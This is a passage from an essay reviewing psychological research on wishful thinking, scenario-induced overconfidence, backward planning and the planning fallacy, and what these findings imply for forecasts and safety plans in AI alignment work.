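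The researchers first repeated the card experiment with a computer telling participants what each card was worth, so that the experimenter couldn't give them any clues, and the effect remained. They then replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Participants won or lost a dollar depending on which answer was true, regardless of which one they chose, and earned 25 cents for choosing correctly. They chose an answer 58% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 52% when it would lose them one, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions hard enough that most people had no idea, such as whether Paris founded its police force in 1667 or 1676, the figures were 48% and 31%.

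Another of their experiments compared the two kinds of answer. When participants had to name the card, they chose the one the researchers were tracking 72% of the time if it won money and 38% if it lost money. When they marked its chances on a sliding scale, the averages were 53% and 48%, respectively. With about two dozen participants, that gap fell just short of statistical significance, so desire may have a small effect on probabilities that the experiment was too small to confirm. In a final experiment, participants gave both a "statistical assessment" and a hunch about every card, and desire raised only the hunches.

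Most of these experiments used cards, but Park, Windschitl and colleagues used a real college basketball game in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*. They assigned each of 269 students a team by coin toss, promised a candy bar if that team won, and stopped the video with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. When asked which team would win, 75% of students named their own, but only 49% did when asked which team was more likely to win. The two questions are logically the same and had the same two possible answers.

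In a second contest, an obstacle race, 82% of participants predicted that their own athlete would win, and 68% said he was more likely to win. Without bias, random assignment should have made both figures about 50%, so this time the likelihood judgments were biased too, though less than the predictions. Nearly all the difference between the two questions came from people supporting the runner who was behind, 82% of whom predicted that he would win, while only 44% said he was more likely to win.

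Park and colleagues think people interpret a request for a prediction partly as an invitation to give a hunch. Specialists may do the same. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study of petroleum exploration in which many experts predicted that a well would succeed after putting its chance of success below 30%.

### When the uncertainty comes from not knowing

A card draw is uncertain because it is random. A trivia question is uncertain only because people don't know the answer. Most real forecasts involve some of both, so in six studies, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, set up events that could combine the two. ("Aleatory" uncertainty comes from chance, and "epistemic" uncertainty from lack of knowledge.)

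In most of the studies, students handled pairs of toy cars and predicted which would win a race down a ramp. Each student had a team and could earn a snack if its cars won often enough. In the first study, when the two cars looked equally fast, students predicted a win for the yellow car 75% of the time if yellow was their team and 43% if it wasn't. When one car was plainly better, the gap was under 8 percentage points. Covering the ramp with bumps and posts, which made the results much more random, didn't change the size of this bias.

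The last two studies, which the researchers analysed together, removed the randomness for some participants. Two cartoon robots each presented a grid of 400 coloured squares, and the robot with more squares of a given colour won. Participants had four seconds, too little time to count the squares. They still tended to predict a win for the robot whose victory would spare them a tedious task. Pooled across all the studies, the effect was about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for this field. However, these were again yes-or-no predictions, and salience may have contributed because every participant had a team or robot of their own.

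Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, offer a different explanation of how desire affects forecasts. They asked 708 baseball fans to estimate probabilities for a game involving their favourite team, then compared the estimates with the average of four statistical models. Under ordinary conditions, fans rated their own team's chances about 15 percentage points higher than the models' average.

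Russo and Corbin thought that part of the gap might come from a wish for consistency, since it is slightly uncomfortable to support a team and also expect it to lose. To strengthen that wish, they had some fans spend three minutes trying to resolve a paradox about prejudice. These fans' forecasts were 18.6 points too high if they first said whom they wanted to win, but only 6.2 points too high if they made the forecast first. Fans who forecast first hadn't yet stated a preference, so they apparently made their forecasts consistent with the facts about the game instead. Among fans who weren't given the paradox, the order of the questions didn't affect the bias.

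Desire probably doesn't account for all of the 15 points. Fans weren't assigned their teams, so fans of different teams may have known different things. In one game, Yankees fans gave their team a chance of winning 24 points above the models' estimate, while Rangers fans put theirs 8 points below. This looks more like exaggerating the difference between a strong team and a weak one than like wishful thinking. Fans also had to name a winner before stating their confidence on a scale that started at 50%, so anyone who picked a team with a 40% chance on a hunch had to overstate its chance by at least 10 points.

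### Which experiment is most like planning for alignment

The experiments with toy cars and robots most closely resemble judgments about AI alignment. People have to judge from incomplete clues whether developers will be able to detect deception in a future AI system, just as participants had to judge the count of squares in the robots' grids, and neither answer is mainly a matter of luck. Nobody can supply the odds of detecting deception, as an experimenter can for a pack of cards, and informed people disagree about which answer the clues support. Windschitl and colleagues found the strongest bias under these conditions.

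People who plan for alignment also make many forecasts without giving a probability. When an author writes that developers will have a reliable test for deception by a certain stage, that is a yes-or-no prediction, the kind of answer that desire affects most. The same author might give a more sober answer if asked for a percentage. A plan full of such predictions could therefore leave its readers more optimistic than its author.

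The comparison is limited in ways that could make the bias stronger or weaker in alignment work. The students knew within the hour which car had won, and Krizan and Windschitl argue that people restrain their wishful thinking when they expect to find out whether they were right. The evidence for motivated reasoning in general, where nobody checks the answer, is much stronger than the evidence for desirability bias in forecasts. Forecasts about superhuman AI may go unchecked for years, so people have less reason to restrain wishful thinking about them. But people who work on alignment have much more reason to think carefully than students with only a snack at stake. Larger rewards for accuracy may not help much, though, since Russo and Corbin mention experiments in which the bias persisted even when researchers offered as much as $50 for an accurate answer.

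Alignment researchers, unlike the students, can also affect the outcome, so some of their extra optimism may be warranted. We can't determine how much from these experiments.

### Unrealistic optimism

A separate and better-known body of research examines whether people think they are luckier than others. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Any one student might be right, but it seemed that the whole group could not be. Weinstein called this "unrealistic optimism".

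Weinstein did not vary how much the students wanted each outcome, so the result is not direct evidence of wishful thinking. He found that the optimism could be partly explained without wishing, because people think of the things in their own favour and forget that others have similar advantages. When he showed students lists of the factors other students had counted in their own favour, their optimism shrank but did not disappear.

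Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that the standard comparison can make unbiased people appear optimistic. Suppose that one person in ten will get a certain disease, and that everyone has taken a perfect test for it. Nine of the ten know that their risk is zero, which is 10 percentage points below the average. The tenth knows that theirs is 100%, which is 90 points above it. These differences average zero. But researchers usually offer a scale that runs from −3, "much less likely than average", to +3, "much more likely". If the nine choose −1 and the tenth chooses +3, the maximum, the average is −0.6. A researcher would report that the group was optimistic, although everyone in it judged their own risk correctly.

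Two further problems have the same effect. A small sample often includes nobody who will suffer a rare misfortune. For a disease that affects one person in ten, this happens in about 35% of samples of ten people. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, so someone who judges their own risk correctly may think it is below average.

These arguments also imply that people should look pessimistic about rare good events. Several researchers had already found this, and it is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to expect the best. Since most of the events studied were rare and bad, Harris and Hahn concluded that much of the evidence for unrealistic optimism was uninformative, though they did not show that people aren't unrealistically optimistic.

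James Shepperd, Weinstein and two co-workers replied in 2013 that the criticism applied mainly to one of four ways of measuring unrealistic optimism, the comparison of a whole group with its own average. A researcher can instead compare each person's estimate with that person's actual risk or with what later happens to them. They also thought the artefacts did less damage to the group comparison than Harris and Hahn had suggested. Their defence seems right, but a better measure of error doesn't show whether desire caused the error.

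Researchers then debated how people react to news. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people change their estimates of their own risks more after good news than after bad. Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and others replied in 2016 that the method could produce this pattern in unbiased people. Neil Garrett and Sharot answered in 2017 that the effect survived several corrections. But in 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues, including Harris and Hahn, found the same lopsided pattern for events that participants considered neither good nor bad, which optimism could hardly explain.

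The disease example also applies to AI companies. If four of five companies each have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident and the fifth has a 50% chance, the average is 14%, and four of them would be correct to say that they are safer than average. A survey in which nearly every company called itself safer than average would therefore not prove that any particular company was deceiving itself.

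### Judging severe outcomes more probable

Some researchers have found a bias in the opposite direction. In 2009 Harris, Adam Corner and Hahn gave participants a visual display that clearly showed an event's probability, and varied how bad the event would be. Participants judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were closer to neutral. Desirability bias would have made the worse event seem less likely.

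Their explanation was that underestimating a risk can do more harm than overestimating it. Losing a house to a flood is much worse than wasting an afternoon filling sandbags. It is therefore sensible to lean towards overestimating, particularly when people can do something about the danger. This may also explain why the card experiments showed no similar effect, since losing a dollar is not severe and participants could not prevent it.

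Joachim Vosgerau suggested a different reason. As Krizan and Windschitl describe it, he thought that having a stake in an outcome excites people, who then mistake the excitement for a sign that the outcome is likely. This would make both good and bad outcomes seem likelier. Lisa de Molière and Harris tried to replicate the work in 2016, using the original design and new ones, but found no support for his explanation.

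Caring about an outcome may also lead people to lower their hopes on purpose, which makes them sound more pessimistic about it. Some brace for bad news so that it will hurt less, and some avoid saying that things will go well for fear of tempting fate.

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe might be too high because the catastrophe would be extremely severe and people believe they can do something to prevent it. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, part of that figure may be a safety margin. That would be reasonable in a warning, but anyone who used the figure to decide how much to spend on precautions would be counting the margin twice.

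The same person could also be too hopeful about a favourite method for preventing the catastrophe. If asked at different times for the chance that AI goes well and the chance that it ends in disaster, they might give answers that add up to more than 100%.

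## Experiments on describing a path to an outcome

Working out how an outcome might happen can make people think it is more likely, even when they have no desire for it. Anyone who writes out a route to safe AI has to imagine it in detail and explain why each step leads to the next, while treating success as a fact. Psychologists have tested how imagining or explaining an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it is, often using outcomes that participants had little reason to care about.

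### Imagining and explaining

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a story in which it happens. They called this the simulation heuristic. It is a reasonable rule of thumb, since events that could come about in many ordinary ways do tend to happen more often. But the ease of imagining an event also depends on things that don't affect its probability, such as whether someone has just asked you to imagine it.

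John Carroll tested this just before the 1976 American presidential election, in a study published in 1978. He asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Similarly, imagining a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team made one seem more likely. Carroll assigned the scenarios, so the participants' own loyalties are unlikely to explain the difference.

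Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, students who imagined catching the disease thought they were more likely to get it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made it seem less likely. If the effect depends on how easy the outcome is to imagine, a planner who tries to work back from success and keeps getting stuck should become more pessimistic, and only a plan that comes together smoothly should make success look likelier than it is.

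Explaining an event has a similar effect. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave students case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain an event in a patient's later life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. Some students knew that the event was hypothetical and that the researchers had no information about what became of the patient. They still judged the event more likely after explaining it.

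Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and concluded that any exercise that requires people to treat a claim as if it were true makes them more confident that it is true. He thought that people temporarily adopt the claim as a frame for the whole problem, which leads them to notice evidence that fits it, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and look for more support. They don't fully undo this when the exercise is over.

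Koehler's description fits backcasting closely, because backcasting begins by telling people to treat success as if it had happened. If he is right, planners could become overconfident even if they avoid the errors in conditional reasoning described earlier and care little about the outcome. However, the experiments he reviewed were short, and most participants had no reason to look for problems. Asking people to explain the opposite outcome as well tends to weaken the effect.

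### Details that make a story more convincing

Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People sometimes judge otherwise, an error Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, from 1983, participants read about Linda, a former student activist. Most thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

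Critics have objected that this may not be a mistake about probability, because a reader who sees both options might reasonably take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". The objection is weaker against another study in the same paper, which is also much closer to planning.

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the chance of events in 1983. One group judged a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other judged a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each forecaster saw only one description, so nobody could have read the shorter one as excluding an invasion.

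The invasion makes the story less probable, because it is one more thing that has to happen, but it also supplies a reason for the suspension. Details in a plan have the same effect. A bare statement that AI companies will agree to slow down doesn't explain why they would. If the author adds that a serious accident frightens the public and that governments then threaten to legislate, the slowdown sounds much more natural, although a slowdown that happens this way can only be less likely than a slowdown of any kind.

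The two averages can't both be right, but it is less clear which group in Istanbul was wrong. Perhaps the forecasters who judged the suspension alone had failed to think of Poland, in which case the longer description gave the other group useful information. The added detail made the event seem about three times as likely, but both averages were below half a percent, so the forecasters still considered it very unlikely.

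In a 1994 experiment by Tversky and Koehler, spelling out the possibilities made students' estimates more accurate. Students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the three estimates added up to 73%. The true figure is over 90%. A planner who finds a workable route that nobody had considered should likewise raise the estimate of success, but it is hard to know by how much.

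### Tetlock's scenario exercise

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He found that "foxes", who drew on many small ideas and were readier to change their minds, made better forecasts than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

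In an experiment described late in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts he calls foxes did worse than average. Tetlock asked some of his experts to work through scenarios about the Japanese economy and about the future of Canada, around the time Quebec was voting on whether to separate. According to Jason Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts first judged whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into branches that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bad feeling between the two sides. The experts' probabilities for the branches added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09.

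Exactly one of the branches would happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. If someone sold one ticket for each branch, paying $100 if that branch happened and nothing otherwise, the full set would be certain to pay exactly $100. Someone whose probabilities summed to 1.58 would consider $158 a fair price for the set, and the average fox would consider $209 fair.

When probabilities add up to more than 100%, forecasters usually rescale them by dividing each one by the total. The forecast may still be wrong after this correction. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up. She then divides the break-up into four vivid stories and gives each of them 20%, while putting the chance that Canada stays together at 78%. Her total is 158%. After rescaling, the chance of a break-up is 51%, even though she has no new evidence about Canada.

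Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. Collins reports that after they adjusted their figures to sum to 1, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. According to LeCompte, in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts when Tetlock pointed out the error, whereas foxes kept some of the weight they had given to the scenarios. Imagining a change also inflated estimates more than imagining no change. Specialists were more susceptible than non-specialists, and Bryan Caplan notes in *Mind Wide Open* (2006) that the worst affected were foxes who specialised in the topic they were judging. Presumably they could fill in the most convincing details.

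The evidence about accuracy, which LeCompte calls limited, is weaker than the evidence about incoherence because it depends on how a few events turned out. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by just over one percentage point. If they had won and Canada had broken up, the foxes' inflated estimates of a break-up might have looked far-sighted, though the sum of 2.09 would still have been a mistake. Part of the inflation may also come from the questionnaire, because people tend to give every item on a list a sizeable probability, so longer lists produce larger totals.

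The same exercise with past events makes it easier to rule out wishful thinking. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked specialists in world politics how easily history could have gone differently, including in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Experts strongly committed to a theory tended to dismiss the idea that a crisis had nearly ended another way. When the researchers encouraged experts to explore particular what-ifs, many were surprised by how possible the alternatives came to seem. But the more effort they put into exploring them, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many scenarios. Few people can have wished that the missile crisis had ended in war, so desire is unlikely to explain the effect.

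Tetlock's experts had to assign probabilities to a full set of outcomes, so anyone could add up the figures and see that something had gone wrong. Someone who plans backward from success usually describes one good outcome in detail and doesn't give probabilities for the rest, so this check can't show whether the description has inflated the estimate.

But scenario work doesn't have to make forecasts worse. Tetlock later helped to run the Good Judgment Project, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment from the project's first year. Some forecasters received about 45 minutes of training in imagining more futures and using decision trees. The training also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. These forecasters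 were more accurate than those with no training, but less accurate than a third group who had learned to use the record of similar past cases and to average several estimates.

The differences were small. Among people who worked alone, the average error score in the first week of a question was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The scenario course combined the imagining with warnings about its dangers, so we can't know from this experiment what the imagining would have done alone.

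### Pessimistic scenarios that people ignore

If describing a path to an outcome always made that outcome seem more likely, planners could offset the optimism from describing success by also describing failure. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues tried something like this in 2000, in five experiments on predicting how long tasks take. They asked people to describe how one of their own tasks might go badly, sometimes along with how it might go well, and then to predict when they would finish.

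People who wrote pessimistic scenarios rated them as less plausible than the optimistic ones and predicted much the same finishing times as people who had not written them. Making a pessimistic scenario more plausible didn't improve their predictions. But participants did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted how long somebody else would take.

Tetlock's foxes, by contrast, took almost every scenario too seriously. One plausible explanation is that they were judging scenarios about Canada, while Newby-Clark's participants were judging their own work. When people have no stake in an outcome, imagining it seems to make them judge it more likely. When the task is their own, they take hopeful scenarios into account but not gloomy ones, so desire may influence which scenarios they believe. Newby-Clark and colleagues also favoured a motivational explanation.

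People who write success-oriented plans often include a section on risks. If the same filter affects these writers, writing the section may do little to lower their estimate of success, though it could still help readers who aren't attached to the plan. However, the tasks in these experiments were small, and people had failed to finish similar tasks on time before. People may also respond differently when told that failure has definitely happened. This is the idea behind the premortem, an exercise in which a team assumes, before carrying out its plan, that the plan has failed and explains why.

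### Planning backwards from a deadline

None of this work compares planning backwards with planning forwards. People who plan forwards also imagine success, so planning backwards may make no difference, or may even help. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, ran what they describe as the first experiments on the question. Project management manuals had long recommended backward planning as a way to get realistic schedules. Wiese and colleagues trace the idea to Lovins and Robinson's energy backcasting.

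Participants were randomly assigned to plan a task from the last step to the first, from the first step to the last, or in whatever order they liked, and then predicted when they would finish. The table gives the average predictions as time to spare before the deadline, so a smaller number is less optimistic.

| Task | Backwards | Forwards | No set order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imaginary date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
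| Writing an imaginary term paper | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online workers' own projects | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners expected to finish later every time, but they didn't expect the work itself to take more hours. Wiese and colleagues think the backward planners allowed more for interruptions, competing demands and delays in getting started, which are the usual reasons people finish late. This result counts against any simple claim that working back from a goal makes people optimistic.

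In the last experiment, the researchers also asked people two weeks later when they had finished. Only the backward planners' predictions were about right on average. They had expected to finish with 2.8 days to spare and finished with 2.6. Forward planners had expected 3.9 days to spare and had 2.0, and people with no set order had expected 3.0 and had 1.8.

Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning removed the bias by making predictions later, without changing when people finished. But in their data, among people who completed their projects, backward planners predicted finishing about 0.7 days later than everyone else and finished about 0.7 days earlier. Neither difference is statistically convincing on its own, so backward planning may have made predictions more realistic, made people finish sooner, or both. The comparison also leaves out 36 people who answered the second questionnaire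 but had not finished their projects, and they were probably among the most overoptimistic.

Wiese and colleagues discuss anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the number an estimate starts from, as another possible explanation for the later predictions. Backward planners start at the deadline, so they may predict a finish near it because they had it in mind first. The researchers doubt that anchoring explains everything, because backward planners went on to write out a full plan, and across the four experiments they reported more obstacles and listed more steps.

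That reply is weaker than it looks, because backward planners anticipated more obstacles only in the two experiments with imaginary tasks. In the two with real projects, they did not anticipate more obstacles or list clearly more steps than other people. The pooled analysis suggests otherwise partly because nearly all of its effect sizes for the fourth experiment are identical to those for the first and don't match the results reported for the fourth, which looks like a copying error.

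If anchoring is the cause, working backwards could make AI planners too hopeful, even though it made the students more cautious. In these experiments, the deadline was later than people expected to finish, so anchoring on it would make their predictions later and more realistic. The target date in a plan for AI may be earlier than any realistic estimate. A planner who works backwards from "reliable oversight of superhuman systems by 2030" could therefore predict a date too close to 2030.

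The experiments were also about when people would finish, and provided little evidence about whether they would. In the third, the researchers excluded 17 students who predicted that they would miss their deadline. A different set of experiments, reported in Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), is more relevant to the chance of success. *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* found that backward planners were more motivated, felt less time pressure and had higher expectations of reaching their goals than forward planners. In *Trying to Get Ahead?*, the Association for Psychological Science suggested that this is because someone who starts from the goal assumes that the effort succeeded, while someone who starts from the present has to think about what might get in the way.

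The backward planners had higher expectations, which is almost exactly the worry about success-oriented planning, but they also performed better. Park, Lu and Hedgcock attribute the gain in motivation to a clearer view of the tasks ahead, especially when the goal was complex to plan. The higher expectations would be a distortion only if they rose more than performance did.

The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can work back from a deadline, realise that the job will take until the last minute, and still feel surer than before of finishing it. But students writing term papers know that the papers can be written, and largely control whether they write them. People planning for alignment have neither that knowledge nor that much control.

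### A puzzle for alignment researchers

*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) describes a more worrying pattern that Raymond Arnold, who designs planning exercises, noticed while testing a workshop. The exercise used Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules of each level by pushing words around. People normally solve it by trial and error, but Arnold told participants to write down a complete solution before making any moves, give a probability for each step, and aim to be right the first time.

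Three fairly junior alignment researchers did this in separate sessions. Each studied a level for a while and decided that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. Each put the chance that the assumption was true at about 70%, tried the plan and failed, then did the same with a second doubtful assumption and a third. All nine assumptions were false. Arnold reports only one estimate that differed from the rest, a 60% from a participant who conceded that he had been wrong before.

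Bad luck is a poor explanation. If the estimates had been sound and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been about 1 in 38,000. The attempts weren't independent, since each person made three at the same level, but even counting each person only once, the chance of three failures at an estimated 70% chance of success is less than 3%.

The participants' remarks are more informative than the score. They said aloud that they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely, and that the level couldn't be solved without it. Needing the assumption therefore seems to have made them judge it more probable, which is what Yudkowsky complained of when he wrote about comfortable improbabilities. Most of the laboratory experiments can only infer this effect from differences between groups.

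Part of their reasoning was sound, however. The designer of a puzzle game guarantees that every level has a solution, so if all the ordinary approaches fail, something surprising must be true, and players should take surprising assumptions more seriously. Their mistake was to give most of the probability to the first one that came to mind. If there were five equally good candidates, including some the player hadn't thought of, each would deserve about 20%. Alignment researchers have less excuse for reasoning this way, since nobody has guaranteed that their problem has a solution within reach.

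Arnold's partner ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results. Some were 90% sure of plans that failed. Arnold later ran it himself with a mixed group of younger and more experienced people in AI safety, several of whom leaned pessimistic, and thought they did better. One found the right plan on the first try. Another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. Someone else made three attempts, with about 50% confidence in each, and was shaken afterwards, having expected surprises but not the ones that came.

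These were workshop sessions, not a controlled experiment. The later group differed from the first three in experience and outlook, and possibly in the levels they played, so there is no way to tell why they did better. Also, no one judged the same assumptions without relying on them to solve a level. It would be easy to show a second group the same unfamiliar game feature and ask only how likely it was to work as the first group had assumed. Arnold doesn't know whether the original three had ever practised estimating probabilities. He points out that puzzles are more counterintuitive than most of reality, although they are also smaller, solvable by design and quick to reveal a mistake.

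He doesn't conclude that people should stop planning backwards. In his experience, working back from the end of a level often solves it faster, because the parts easiest to play with at the start tend to be distractions.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from such puzzles. In *Alignment is not all you need* (2025), he argues that solving a complicated problem in one attempt is close to impossible, so it is more sensible to avoid situations that require it than to practise harder at it. Researchers understand AI much better than they did a few years ago and will understand more. Writing a complete plan now would commit them to today's ideas about which problems matter, when they could learn more first.

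Arnold replied that real plans won't cover the whole path from start to finish, but that people waste effort if they never picture how their work connects to the hard parts of the problem. Vaintrob largely agreed, and said that Arnold's essay wasn't the main target of his criticism. He also accepted that it is suspicious when people are bad at reasoning backwards and think they are good at it. He objected to the advice that others had drawn from the exercise, which doesn't affect the nine failed predictions.

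The exercise also suggests a difficulty for his own recommendation. Learning as you go only helps if you change your estimates when something fails. The three researchers got immediate, unambiguous feedback, yet after two failures they still estimated 70%, or in one case perhaps 60%.

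## Records of real projects

People whose projects have run late for years often learn as little from failure as Arnold's three alignment researchers did. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, giving the example of scientists and writers who keep missing their own schedules.

Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners underestimate how long projects will take because they study the case in front of them and neglect the record of similar cases. Builders finish on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but when there are many, the chance of at least one can be high. Adding a safety margin rarely helps enough, because people start from the original date and don't move far from it. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes contributes, but noted that people often make the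 same error even when they are penalized for it.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year of Friday meetings, the members, Kahneman included, each estimated how much longer they would need, and the answers centred on two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had already known this when he gave his own estimate of about two years. The team finished eight years later.

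### Student theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. They asked each student for a best estimate of when the thesis would be ready, then for estimates assuming everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could.

| Estimate | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
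|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than their worst-case prediction. That average understates how long they took, because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. But students who expected to take longer generally did, so a planner may know quite well which parts of a plan will be slow and still badly misjudge the total.

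In a second study, students were on average 74% sure they would finish a piece of schoolwork by the date they gave, but 37% did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were only trying to make a good impression.

Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% were about earlier projects, and 3% were about what might go wrong. When asked, people could remember being late, but they blamed one-off causes, and did so more than when they explained a friend's lateness. Someone who thinks last term's essay was late only because the printer broke won't treat it as evidence that this one will be late.

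Reminding people of their record isn't enough to change this. Before predicting when they would finish a one-hour computer assignment, some students recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline. They were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe how the assignment could take as long as their work usually did. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, however. They still missed by about two days, but were as likely to be too late as too early.

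These students planned in whatever way came naturally, so their results show how optimistic planners are in general, but not how working backward from success affects that optimism. In the experiments by Wiese and colleagues, backward planning made people less optimistic about when they would finish.

### Large projects

The best-known records of large projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies how they go wrong. His database holds more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, including Olympic Games and nuclear power stations, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. His co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that a little under half finished on budget, and about 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), Alexander Budzier, another co-author, says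 that only about 0.5% finished on budget and on time and delivered the promised benefits.

If every forecast were a sound midpoint, with an even chance that the result would be better or worse, half of all projects would meet each target. If the three targets were also independent, one project in eight would meet them all, so even unbiased planners would miss at least one target most of the time. Far fewer than one in eight real projects meet all three. But close to half come in on budget, so the cost forecasts look fairly sound if we only count hits and misses.

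Project records look worse when we also consider how far projects missed their targets. *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (Flyvbjerg, 2016) reports that rail projects cost on average 40% more than forecast and attracted 34% fewer passengers. Success rates also depend heavily on which projects are sampled. In a sample of 3,022 projects reported by the trade site Project Controls Online, 27% were on budget, 2.8% were on budget and on time, and 0.2% met all three targets.

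### Mistakes, lies and selection

Some planners believe their forecasts, as the students did. Others understate the cost to get a project approved, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. When San Francisco's Transbay Terminal went about $300 million over budget, the former mayor Willie Brown said the first budget for such projects is "really just a down payment" and that nobody would approve them if they saw the real cost.

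Overruns can also happen when estimates are honest and unbiased, because governments tend to choose the cheapest proposal. Suppose five contractors bid for a bridge that would cost any of them £100 million, and their estimates are right on average, with a typical error of £15 million. The lowest bid will average about £83 million, so the bridge will run about 20% over. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the lowest cost in place of the highest chance of success. Choosing the lowest bid also rewards lying, since an honest bid loses to a dishonest one. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) argues that the projects that look best on paper, and so get built, tend to have the most distorted estimates.

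The cause is hard to tell from the overruns alone. In a 2002 study of transport projects, Flyvbjerg and two co-workers concluded that planners were mostly lying, partly because overruns had not shrunk in 70 years and honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. The larger 2016 sample shows no clear improvement in costs either. But Buehler's students had not learned from their mistakes, and they had nothing to gain from a low estimate. Choosing the lowest bid would also produce an overrun every time, however much each bidder had learned. Better evidence would be a private estimate that differed from the published one, or an estimate from someone who gained nothing if the project went ahead.

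Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed the record itself in 2018, arguing that the 2002 data were cherry-picked and that the planning fallacy lacked empirical backing as an explanation for overruns. Love and others later added that projects suffer from pessimism as well as optimism. Flyvbjerg did select projects by whether data were available, and he rejected about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data as unreliable. His sample could make projects look better than they are, since well-run projects may keep better records, or worse, since auditors may write more about disasters.

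The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. Flyvbjerg uses the estimate at the time of the decision to build. If a city approves a four-lane bridge and later decides that it wants six lanes, the extra cost counts as an overrun, even if nobody misjudged the cost of the four-lane bridge. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, says that the organisers of the London 2012 Olympics reset their budget partway through and so presented a large overrun as a small saving.

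### What the cause means for a company's safety plan

Suppose an AI company announces that it will have a reliable way to oversee its most capable systems within three years. If its staff sincerely believe this and are too optimistic, the company has probably based its hiring and release dates on the same mistake, and the staff will be as surprised as anyone when the method is late. Reference class forecasting might help by showing them how long similar work has taken.

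If the company is understating the difficulty to reassure regulators or investors, its staff may already have a longer private estimate, and explaining the planning fallacy to them wouldn't help. Outsiders would learn more by asking for internal estimates or consulting researchers who don't depend on the company. The company may also be better prepared for delay than its plan suggests.

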